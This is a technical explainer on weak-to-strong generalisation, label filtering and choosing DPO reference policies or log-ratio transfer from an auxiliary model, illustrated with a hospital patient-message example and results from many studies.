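A labeller does its work before the target is trained, whereas a grader scores the target's outputs throughout training. The auxiliary model either answers each prompt in a large unlabelled set or ranks other models' answers to it. Developers then use the answers for supervised fine-tuning of the target, or the rankings as preference pairs for DPO. The hospital could have its auxiliary model choose between two draft replies to each of 100,000 patient messages and train the target on those choices.

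The labels don't change once training starts, so the target can't discover by trial and error what the auxiliary model mistakenly rewards. Physicians can also check the labels beforehand and remove bad ones. But like a fixed set of expert labels, they cover only drafts written before training.

The auxiliary model is often smaller and weaker than the target, but a target trained on its labels often ends up better than the auxiliary model, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation. If the target reproduced the labels perfectly, it would reproduce their mistakes too and be only as good as the auxiliary model.

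### How a target can surpass its teacher

Suppose the auxiliary model sorts messages into urgent and routine and is right 80% of the time. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that it mislabels a message like $x$. With enough data, the target learns whichever label is more common for such messages, and that label is correct whenever

$$e(x)<\tfrac12$$

If the errors are random, $e(x)$ is 0.2 for every message. Among nine similar messages, the majority label is wrong about 2% of the time, so the target can become almost perfect even though a fifth of its training labels are wrong.

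Now suppose the auxiliary model is always right except on the 20% of messages that mention both chest pain and anxiety, which it always labels routine. Its accuracy is still 80%, but $e(x)$ is 1 for those messages. The target learns that chest pain with anxiety is routine, and more labels only make it more certain, because systematic errors follow a rule that the target can learn as easily as the correct ones.

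To average out the random errors, the target must also recognise which messages are alike. A model trained on a lot of medical text may already treat "tight chest" and "pressure behind the breastbone" as the same complaint, so it only has to learn from the labels what to do with that complaint.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on true labels, then trained larger models on the labels these teachers produced. They measured how much of the performance gap between the teacher and a larger model trained on true labels this method recovered. On 22 language classification tasks, the larger model recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest models often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the larger model recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when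 the two models were closer in size.

The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, is closest to what the hospital needs. On this task, the larger model usually recovered only about 10%.

The team also compared kinds of labeling error. In one experiment, the teacher used a subset of the larger model's own features, so the larger model could easily imitate the teacher and barely improved on it. When the team instead randomly flipped true labels to match the teacher's accuracy, the larger model did far better than the labels it was trained on. In another experiment, the team added the teacher's label to every prompt as an opinion, so the larger model could easily copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

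One remedy is to let the target partly trust itself. The confidence loss replaces the teacher's probability $f_w(x)$ with a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the target's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If the auxiliary model gives a message a 30% chance of being urgent and the target is fairly sure it is, the mixture is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times1=0.65$, and training now pushes the target towards "urgent". With the smallest teacher and the largest target, training on this mixture raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

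The confidence loss doesn't work everywhere, because a target that is confidently wrong will reinforce its own mistakes. In later tests for *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 taught a 14-billion-parameter model to answer reading questions. The larger model ended up worse than its teacher with the confidence loss, but slightly better with plain fine-tuning.

For the preference task, Burns and colleagues used a different method. They trained the target to predict the text of the conversations and responses before using any preference labels, which raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. The hospital could do the same with its archive of messages and replies, without new expert work.

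### When the target learns the errors

A target that surpasses its teacher early in training may not stay ahead. In the 2023 experiments, targets much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point, as judged by true labels, raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 points compared with training to the end. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the teacher's labels instead gave a result 10 points lower than using true labels.

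Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that helps to explain this. For classification, write $E$ for a model's error and $D$ for the disagreement between target and teacher, both measured as KL divergences. Then, for some constant $C$,

$$E_{\text{target}}\;\ge\;E_{\text{teacher}}-C\sqrt{D}$$

The target can improve on its teacher, the auxiliary model, only to the extent that the two disagree, but training on the teacher's labels tends to reduce that disagreement. The same analysis shows that a target that closely imitates its teacher also inherits the teacher's calibration, so an overconfident teacher produces an overconfident target.

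### Choosing which labels to use

Another way to keep the target from learning errors is to remove them before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a small model answer each mathematics question ten times, used the most common answer as the label, and kept the question only if enough answers agreed. On school-level problems, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model teaching a 67-billion-parameter one, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 51% to 83%.

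Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the target got worse. On a harder set of problems, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The filter was removing the hard and unusual questions, which in a hospital would include those about rare diseases.

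The team had the newly trained target answer each discarded question ten times, added the consistent answers to the training set, and trained the original target again on everything. The share of the gap closed on the school-level problems rose to 90%. With Llama models it reached 120%, but the gap was under six points, so the last step amounted to only 1.2 points of accuracy on 1,319 questions, which is within the margin of error.

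#### Using labels only where the target needs them

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* starts instead from what the target already knows. The researchers trained the target to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability was above 0.8, they used the target's own answer as the label. Otherwise, they used the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

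With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter target, the share recovered rose from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on reading questions and from 21% to 45% on commonsense questions. Each gain amounted to about 2.5 points of accuracy. On the commonsense questions, the whole gain depended on identifying when to ignore the teacher. On the science questions, adjusting labels towards their neighbours was enough to produce most of the gain.

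The self-knowledge test requires true labels, which the team took from a separate set of science exam questions. The test transferred well to other science questions, but on mathematics it was slightly worse than chance at identifying which questions the target could answer. A hospital would have to check it against physicians' labels before relying on it.

#### Reading the auxiliary model's internal state

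A model's internal state can contain signs that an answer is wrong even when the answer sounds confident. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate whether the teacher's answer was correct from its internal state after the last token. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select labels on five other sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two pairs of models.

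| | OLMo2-1B teaching OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaching Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Target before training | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Trained on randomly chosen labels | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Trained on labels selected by an existing grader | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| Trained on the teacher's most confident labels, with five examples in its prompt | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| Trained on labels selected by the trust network | 80.9 | 84.9 |
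| Trained on true labels | 81.2 | 85.2 |

The trust network nearly matched true labels in both cases. The Qwen teacher was right only about half the time, but 98% of the labels the network kept were correct. Those labels were presumably for easier examples, which fits earlier evidence that training on easy examples recovers most of the gain from training on hard ones.

The Qwen target also improved by 6.5 points after training on randomly chosen labels from a teacher much worse than itself. It can't have learned many new facts from them. More likely, it learned how to handle the task and applied knowledge it already had.

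The method needs two things a hospital may not have: access to the auxiliary model's internal state, which a vendor's interface wouldn't normally provide, and known answers in the same format as the new task. It worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. If only answer probabilities are available, a hospital could instead use the auxiliary model's confidence after it has seen a few examples. This worked almost as well for the Qwen pair, but clearly worse for OLMo.

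Developers can also try to make better labels instead of discarding bad ones. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) generates answers with a small model from tokens that preference tuning made more probable. Larger models trained on these answers did better on two tests of instruction-following than models trained on the small model's ordinary answers. The method reduces noise in the small model's answers, but it would also strengthen any wrong preference the model learned during tuning.

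### What pretraining contributes

Most of these explanations assume that the target brings relevant knowledge from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They used labels from a 1-billion-parameter model to train each checkpoint to judge which responses are more helpful or harmless.

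The earliest copies failed to surpass their teacher. Later ones did, and then the results levelled off and fluctuated. A copy's loss on held-out text, the usual measure of pretraining progress, was a worse predictor of success than how well a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from the copy's internal state. For the hospital, this means a target's general quality is an imperfect guide to whether it will learn well from weak labels about medicine.

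The team also analysed a simplified model in which pretraining puts the target near the truth and training on weak labels then moves it closer. After long training, the squared distance from the truth is at most about

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ bounds the random noise in them, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training on true labels pulls towards the truth. The teacher's systematic error is at most $\phi$. Smaller steps shrink the first term, but neither smaller steps nor more labels shrink the second. Halving the systematic error cuts the second term to a quarter.

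Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the target filters out the teacher's random variation, but anything the teacher can't represent limits what the target can learn. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions under which the target's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error tenfold would cut the target's a hundredfold, and other conditions under which the target doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

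Systematic errors don't always pass to the target, however. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines how fast errors fall as data grows. A suitably tuned target can always improve on a badly tuned teacher's rate if most of the teacher's error is random, and can sometimes do so even if most of it is systematic. The target can't improve on the rate of an optimally tuned teacher.

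Pretraining is one possible explanation, and the target's limited capacity is another. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a target that has exactly the teacher's capacity and learns from a limited number of labels. Such a target doesn't have room to copy its teacher completely, so it may not learn some of the teacher's errors. These are simple mathematical models, and they don't show how much each mechanism matters in a large language model.

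### Labelling data in a new domain

A team with expert labels in one domain may want to use the target model in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this situation in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They had human preferences for summaries of informal Reddit posts (the source domain) and wanted good summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles (the target domain).

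Their remedy, which they call pseudo-labelling, was to have Llama-3.3-70B write up to three summaries of each news article. They paired each of these, as the preferred output, with the summary that came with the article, as the rejected one, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs. This reverses the weak-to-strong setting, because the auxiliary model was much larger than the target. It was also a general model, not one tuned for news.

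The team also had the large model write summaries of the Reddit posts, to separate the effect of the domain from the effect of a better writer. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's news summary to the original.

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, from people | 36.07% | 58.09% |
| Reddit, synthetic | 44.15% | 62.88% |
| News, synthetic | 83.37% | 78.50% |

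With DPO, replacing the human Reddit data with synthetic Reddit data added 4.8 points, and switching from synthetic Reddit data to synthetic news data added another 15.6. The domain of the data mattered much more than whether it was human or synthetic. Training on only a tenth of the synthetic news pairs still gave 77.08%.

The win rates probably exaggerate the improvement in quality, because training taught the small model to write the kind of summary that the judge, GPT-5-nano, already tended to choose. In a check of 200 news pairs and cooking-advice pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the large model's output over the original more than 96% of the time in both domains.

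#### The loss of variety

The trained models also became repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.24 after DPO on human Reddit preferences and 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news pairs. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses". Phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of the summaries, close to the large model's rate, compared with 0.2% of human-written ones.

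The judge didn't penalise this because it evaluated one summary at a time. Physicians comparing individual drafts at a hospital could likewise approve hundreds of replies that all open with the same reassurance, whatever the patient wrote.

The team preserved more variety by training a grader on the same synthetic pairs and then using reinforcement learning with GRPO. The diversity score was 0.25 and the win rate was 80.19%. This is a reason to consider training a grader even when a full set of labels is available.

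The team also moved from engineering to cooking questions. An ordinary judge found little difference between the domains, even though models trained only on engineering data often answered cooks as if they were engineers. When the team told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, these models lost three to four points, while the model trained with DPO on synthetic cooking data gained 3.5.

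### When the target lacks the knowledge

In most of these experiments, the target already had much of the knowledge it needed, because web text is full of school mathematics, science trivia, news summaries and opinions about helpful answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results too optimistic.

In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs for a newer vision model that had been trained on images without labels. The newer model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels. But it had already learned visual features that separate the categories, so it only had to learn which label went with each category.

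In an expert domain, the target may not know enough to recognize wrong labels. If a hospital changed its anticoagulant protocol last month, the target's pretraining data won't include the new protocol, so the target can't tell which dosing labels are wrong and will learn any error the auxiliary model makes consistently. The confidence loss, which reinforces the target's own predictions, could even make it favor the old protocol. Knowledge of the new protocol has to come from documents, search or experts.

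At the other extreme, a target that already has the knowledge may not need the labels. For the largest models in the 2023 experiments, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, and today's models are far more capable. Weak labels are most useful between these extremes, when the target knows the medicine but a prompt doesn't get it to apply that knowledge as the physicians want.

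The experiments also don't show how well a target learns from a teacher tuned on a few hundred physicians' judgements. Such a teacher is likely to have systematic gaps where the physicians judged few cases, and its labels may be even worse on unfamiliar cases. Training the target on the teacher's full probabilities instead of selected labels wouldn't avoid the problem, since *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that directly imitating a weaker model can also damage abilities the target already has.

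### Rules for filtering labels

1. **Test the target first.** Give it a few physician-labelled examples and any relevant protocol in its prompt. If it then matches the physicians, the hospital doesn't need the auxiliary model's labels. If it fails even with the protocol in front of it, weak labels are unlikely to help.
2. **Look for patterns in the errors.** Physicians should check about 200 randomly chosen labels and sort the mistakes by type of message. A type that makes up 5% of messages will appear only about ten times, so suspicious types need a larger sample. Where the auxiliary model is wrong more often than right, the hospital should discard its labels and ask physicians for new ones.
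3. **Use consistency to remove random errors only.** Asking the auxiliary model the same question ten times exposes guesses. It won't expose a false rule, because a model that always calls chest pain with anxiety routine will agree with itself ten times out of ten.
4. **Filter within each type of message.** A single cut-off for the whole dataset will keep refill requests and discard rare diseases. Keeping the most reliable half of each type preserves the mix, and physicians can label types for which even the best half is poor.
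5. **Return to the discarded messages.** After a first round of training, the target can answer them several times. Its consistent answers can join the training set once physicians have checked a sample, and the remaining messages are a good use of the physicians' time.
6. **Compare the filter with chance.** The hospital should train one copy of the target on the filtered labels and another on a random selection of the same size. In the Qwen experiment, an existing grader selected labels that worked less well than random ones.
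7. **Choose the stopping point with expert labels.** Agreement with the auxiliary model keeps rising while the target learns its mistakes. A separate set of physician labels, which the hospital hasn't used to train the auxiliary model or the filter, is a safer guide.
8. **Read many outputs together.** Physicians should look at replies to 50 different messages side by side, along with several replies to the same message. If the replies have become interchangeable, the hospital can mix in real clinician replies or use the labels to train a grader instead.

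## Using the auxiliary model as the reference policy, or transferring what tuning changed in it

Developers with access to an auxiliary model's probabilities can use it as the reference policy, or they can use the log-ratio reward to transfer only what tuning changed. The same target model can give quite different answers depending on which option they choose, for reasons that follow from the exact solution of the training objective.

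### The exact solution of the objective

For a single prompt, with the sum running over all possible outputs, the objective of average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side moves the reward inside the logarithm. The values of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper policy:

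$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

It multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are only two possible replies, equally probable under the reference policy and with rewards 1 and 0, the reply with reward 1 gets a probability of 62% with $\beta=2$ and above 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$.

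In this solution, if one reply is $k$ times as probable as another under the reference policy, the two become equally probable only when the less probable reply's reward is higher by $\beta\ln k$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $k=1{,}000$, the required difference in reward is about 0.69. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

### From the solution to DPO

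Developers can't calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the target in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$:

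$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred reply a log-probability of −120 and the rejected reply −115. If the target begins as a copy of the reference policy, the loss starts at 0.69. If training changes the target's log-probabilities to −110 and −120, the preferred reply has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is then $-\log\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.20.

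A low loss doesn't guarantee that the target gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference policy had favoured the rejected reply by 30 instead of 5, the same changes would have given the same loss and left the rejected reply 15 ahead. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward implied by the trained model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raised the second figure to 60.5%.

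### A domain model as the reference policy

If every output earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and $\pi^*$ equals the reference policy. When the auxiliary model is the reference policy, $\pi^*$ is therefore identical to the auxiliary model, including its faults. Matching the auxiliary model's probabilities directly would lead to the same result.

Rewards often don't measure part of a task. Suppose the hospital's grader judges tone well but gives the same score to two replies that differ only in a drug dose. If the hospital trains the target against this grader with a cardiology model as the reference policy, the target's doses will drift towards the cardiology model's. With the usual reference policy, a frozen copy of the target, the doses would stay close to what they were before training. The reference policy should therefore be whichever model is better at what the reward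 doesn't measure.

The effect is narrower in DPO, which trains only on the preference pairs it has. If physicians split evenly on a pair, the loss is lowest when the target model's odds between the two replies equal the reference policy's. On prompts without pairs, the target can move towards the auxiliary model only through generalisation.

### Passing on only the change

The alternative is to use the log-ratio reward, $\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{untuned}}(y)\big)$, which compares the auxiliary model's probabilities after and before tuning. The reference policy remains the target's own starting point. Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

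$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{untuned}}(y)}\right)^{s}$$

where the strength $s$ is $1/\beta$. An output that tuning made twice as probable in the auxiliary model gets twice the weight in the target at $s=1$, and four times the weight at $s=2$.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Tuning moved the auxiliary model from A towards B and left C alone.

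| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Auxiliary model, untuned | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Auxiliary model, tuned | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ideal target: auxiliary model as reference policy, flat reward | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ideal target: log-ratio reward, $s=0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Ideal target: log-ratio reward, $s=1$ | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Ideal target: log-ratio reward, $s=2$ | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

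At $s=1$, the ratios are 0.4, 1.75 and 1. Multiplying them by the target's probabilities gives 0.24, 0.525 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 0.865 gives about 0.28, 0.61 and 0.12.

The two methods differ more when the target has learned something the auxiliary model hasn't. Suppose C is a rare diagnosis and the target initially gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The log-ratio reward lowers C only to 0.38, because tuning taught the auxiliary model nothing about it. Using the auxiliary model as the reference policy with a flat reward lowers C to 0.10. The ratio cancels whatever the auxiliary model had in common before and after tuning, including gaps in what it had learned, but it passes on every change tuning made, including any bias.

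The ratio can give too much weight to outputs that remain improbable under the tuned auxiliary model. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a strange answer from 0.01% to 1% in the auxiliary model, a ratio of 100. If the answer had a 5% probability under the target model, the formula raises it to about 84%. Limiting the ratio to 5 would hold it to 21%.

### Does a stronger reference policy help?

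Research on the choice of reference policy has mostly used general chat models, so it offers only indirect evidence about domain models. Liu, Liu and Cohan used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored. In some runs each model served as its own reference policy, and in others one of two stronger models did. The table gives the best score for each combination on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers to everyday instructions and the scores are corrected for answer length.

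| Reference policy | Its own score | Mistral target | Tulu 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The target's starting point | | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Tulu 2 is based on Llama 2, so each stronger reference policy helped only the target from its own family. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference policy has to be similar enough to the target to help, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. Four combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for Tulu 2 was only 0.7 points. The models didn't need to share a vocabulary, because DPO uses only the probabilities of whole outputs.

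The one large gain was less useful than it looks. The Mistral target reached 20.25 with a reference policy of the same size that already scored 20.55, so a developer could have used the reference policy instead. A hospital should make the same comparison before using its domain model as a reference policy.

The best penalty strength, $\beta$, also changed with the reference policy. It was 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the target's starting point, and Tulu 2 degenerated at 0.005. When the reference was a suitable stronger model, the best $\beta$ was 1.0. This makes sense because a strong penalty does less harm when it keeps the target close to a good model.

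Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, found that a reference policy's own alignment can matter more than its size. They trained a target model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, with each of three reference policies and averaged its scores on four multiple-choice tests. The average rose from 65.84 to 68.87 with the target's starting point as the reference policy, to 67.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and to 70.13 with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training. That last model was also the best reference policy for a second target. Compatibility could also explain this result, since the best reference policy was the same size as its targets.

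Kim and colleagues then split the preference data into two parts, trained on the first, and used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference policy for the second. A 10.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data. But the improvement required training on the easier data first. With a random split the model scored 72.56, so a better-aligned reference policy did not help by itself.

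### The reference policy as a weight on each pair

Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO offers another way to understand these results. In each DPO update, the size of the push from a preference pair is proportional to

$$w=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

When the target starts as a copy of the reference policy, the two terms cancel and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A different reference policy gives the pairs different weights from the start. For example, with $\beta=0.05$ and a target that assigns both replies the same probability, the weight is 0.73 if the reference policy's log-probability is 20 higher for the preferred reply, and 0.27 if it is 20 higher for the rejected reply.

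With a domain-tuned reference policy, pairs on which the physicians contradict the auxiliary model get the least weight. Some of these pairs are mislabelled, and ignoring them is an advantage. Others could correct the auxiliary model's mistakes, but the weighting reduces their influence too.

Pan and colleagues used a tuned copy of the target, rather than a domain model, as the reference policy. They trained the target once with DPO or a similar method to produce this reference, then trained the original target on the same preference pairs. Across four targets of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult instructions. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 62.9 to 68.8, but one of the eight comparisons showed a small loss.

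Pre-DPO takes about twice as much training as ordinary DPO, but the extra training doesn't explain the gain. When Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.3 after one pass of ordinary DPO, 35.2 after two passes, and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

#### Should the reference policy have seen the pairs?

Kim and colleagues warn against using a reference policy that has already been trained on the preference pairs. On one dataset, their untuned model gave the rejected outputs a higher log-probability than the preferred ones, by 38.6 on average. Training on other data reduced this gap to 25.1, while training on the dataset's own pairs reversed it, putting the preferred outputs ahead by 84.4. They see the last figure as a likely sign of overfitting and point out that the training data of public models is often unknown.

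Pan and colleagues found the opposite in practice. They split a dataset in half, trained a reference policy on each half, and tried both policies on each half. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, a reference policy from the other half gave 12.9, and one from the same half gave 13.9. On the second half, all three scores were between 13.8 and 14.1.

The weights may explain how both could be right. If the overfitted reference policy guided the untuned model with $\beta=0.05$, a typical pair would have a weight of 0.998. Almost every pair would then get nearly full weight, so the weights would no longer separate good pairs from bad ones. Pan and colleagues trained their reference policies for only one pass over the data, which probably kept the policies from overfitting that much.

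#### Combining several reference policies

A hospital might want to keep its target close both to its starting point and to a domain model. Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the reference policy in the DPO loss with a combination of several:

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\left(\sum_k \frac{c_k}{\pi_k(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

The weights $c_k$ add up to 1. The combination is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller of two values than an ordinary average is. In the three-answer example, combining the untrained target and the tuned auxiliary model with equal weights gives 0.30, 0.42 and 0.10, or 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12 after rescaling.

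Models from different families can assign very different probabilities to the same long text. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far the second model's log-probability may be from the first's. With a limit of 5%, if the first is −200, the second must be between −210 and −190.

This limit was essential. On one small, difficult dataset, ordinary DPO had an accuracy of 0.54 in predicting which of two responses people or AI judges had preferred. Adding a second reference policy from another family lowered the accuracy to 0.45 without the limit and raised it to 0.61 with it. A second reference policy from the same family reached 0.56 with the limit. A dissimilar model can therefore be more useful than a similar one, provided that its effect on the reference policy is limited.

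Across three datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand pairs, the method improved a Llama 2 target's accuracy by about 3 to 7 points. Because the formula that ranks the responses still includes the second model, these figures don't show that the target writes better answers. When GPT-4o compared answers to 300 prompts, it rated the method's answer more helpful 45% of the time and DPO's 31%. Le and colleagues calculated the reference log-probabilities once, before training, so the extra models added little computation.

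### Training on the log-ratio

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, turned the log-ratio formula into a loss that needs no grader or preference pairs. For an output $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{untuned}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

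Here $\pi_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the target model before training. Suppose tuning raised an output's log-probability in the auxiliary model from −85 to −80. The loss is then zero when training has raised that output's log-probability in the target by 5 (at $s=1$) or by 10 (at $s=2$). The outputs come from an existing dataset, and the method works even with rejected responses. Feng and colleagues' later method uses the same log-ratio but applies it to outputs the target has just generated.

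Zhu and colleagues tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 with DPO and transferred the change to the 7-billion-parameter version. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard.

| | Ordinary target (instruction-tuned) | Base target (after supervised fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary model, before and after tuning | 2.4 → 4.0 | 0.9 → 2.6 |
| Target before training | 39.7 | 5.3 |
| Target after DPO on the same data | 39.3 | 10.7 |
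| Target after log-ratio transfer | 49.6 | 29.0 |

Tuning improved the small model by 1.6 points, and transferring the change to the large model improved it by almost 10. Training the large model directly on the preference data didn't help. The transfer also left general ability intact. The instruction-tuned target's average on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness rose from 65.5 to 66.6.

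Zhu and colleagues can't explain why the effect grows, but the strength may be part of the reason. In a separate dialogue experiment, they used the equivalent of $s=10$, which raises every ratio to its tenth power and would put B above 99.8% in the three-answer example. High strength amplifies bad changes as well as good ones, so mistakes in tuning do more harm.

In a second, far less successful experiment, Zhu and colleagues transferred the whole difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the small model to the large base model, whose Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They attribute the weak result to the lack of supervised fine-tuning, which supplies high-quality knowledge. All the models came from the Qwen2 family, so the results don't show whether the transfer works between families.

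### Applying the change during generation

Developers can also apply the log-ratio while the target writes, without changing its weights. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, before turning these numbers into probabilities. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the combined logits are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{target}}+s\,(\ell_{\mathrm{tuned}}-\ell_{\mathrm{untuned}})$$

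Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. It applies the formula one token at a time, which only approximates the solution for whole outputs, because the exact solution would also favour tokens that lead to good continuations. At $s=1$, the approximation is exact if the target and the untuned auxiliary model are the same, but it may not be if they differ.

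In the main experiment, the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B guided the 70-billion-parameter base model. This closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its official chat version over five measures, but the results varied widely between measures. On open-ended instructions, the guided model's win rate was 88.0%, close to the chat version's 90.4%. On school mathematics, guidance closed only about half of the gap, raising accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat version.

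#### When the auxiliary model holds the knowledge

The experiment closest to the hospital's situation used computer code. The auxiliary model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama 2 7B trained further on code. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts was correct.

| | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Code specialist (7B) alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B target, untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
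| 13B target, guided | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B target, tuned directly | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B target, untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
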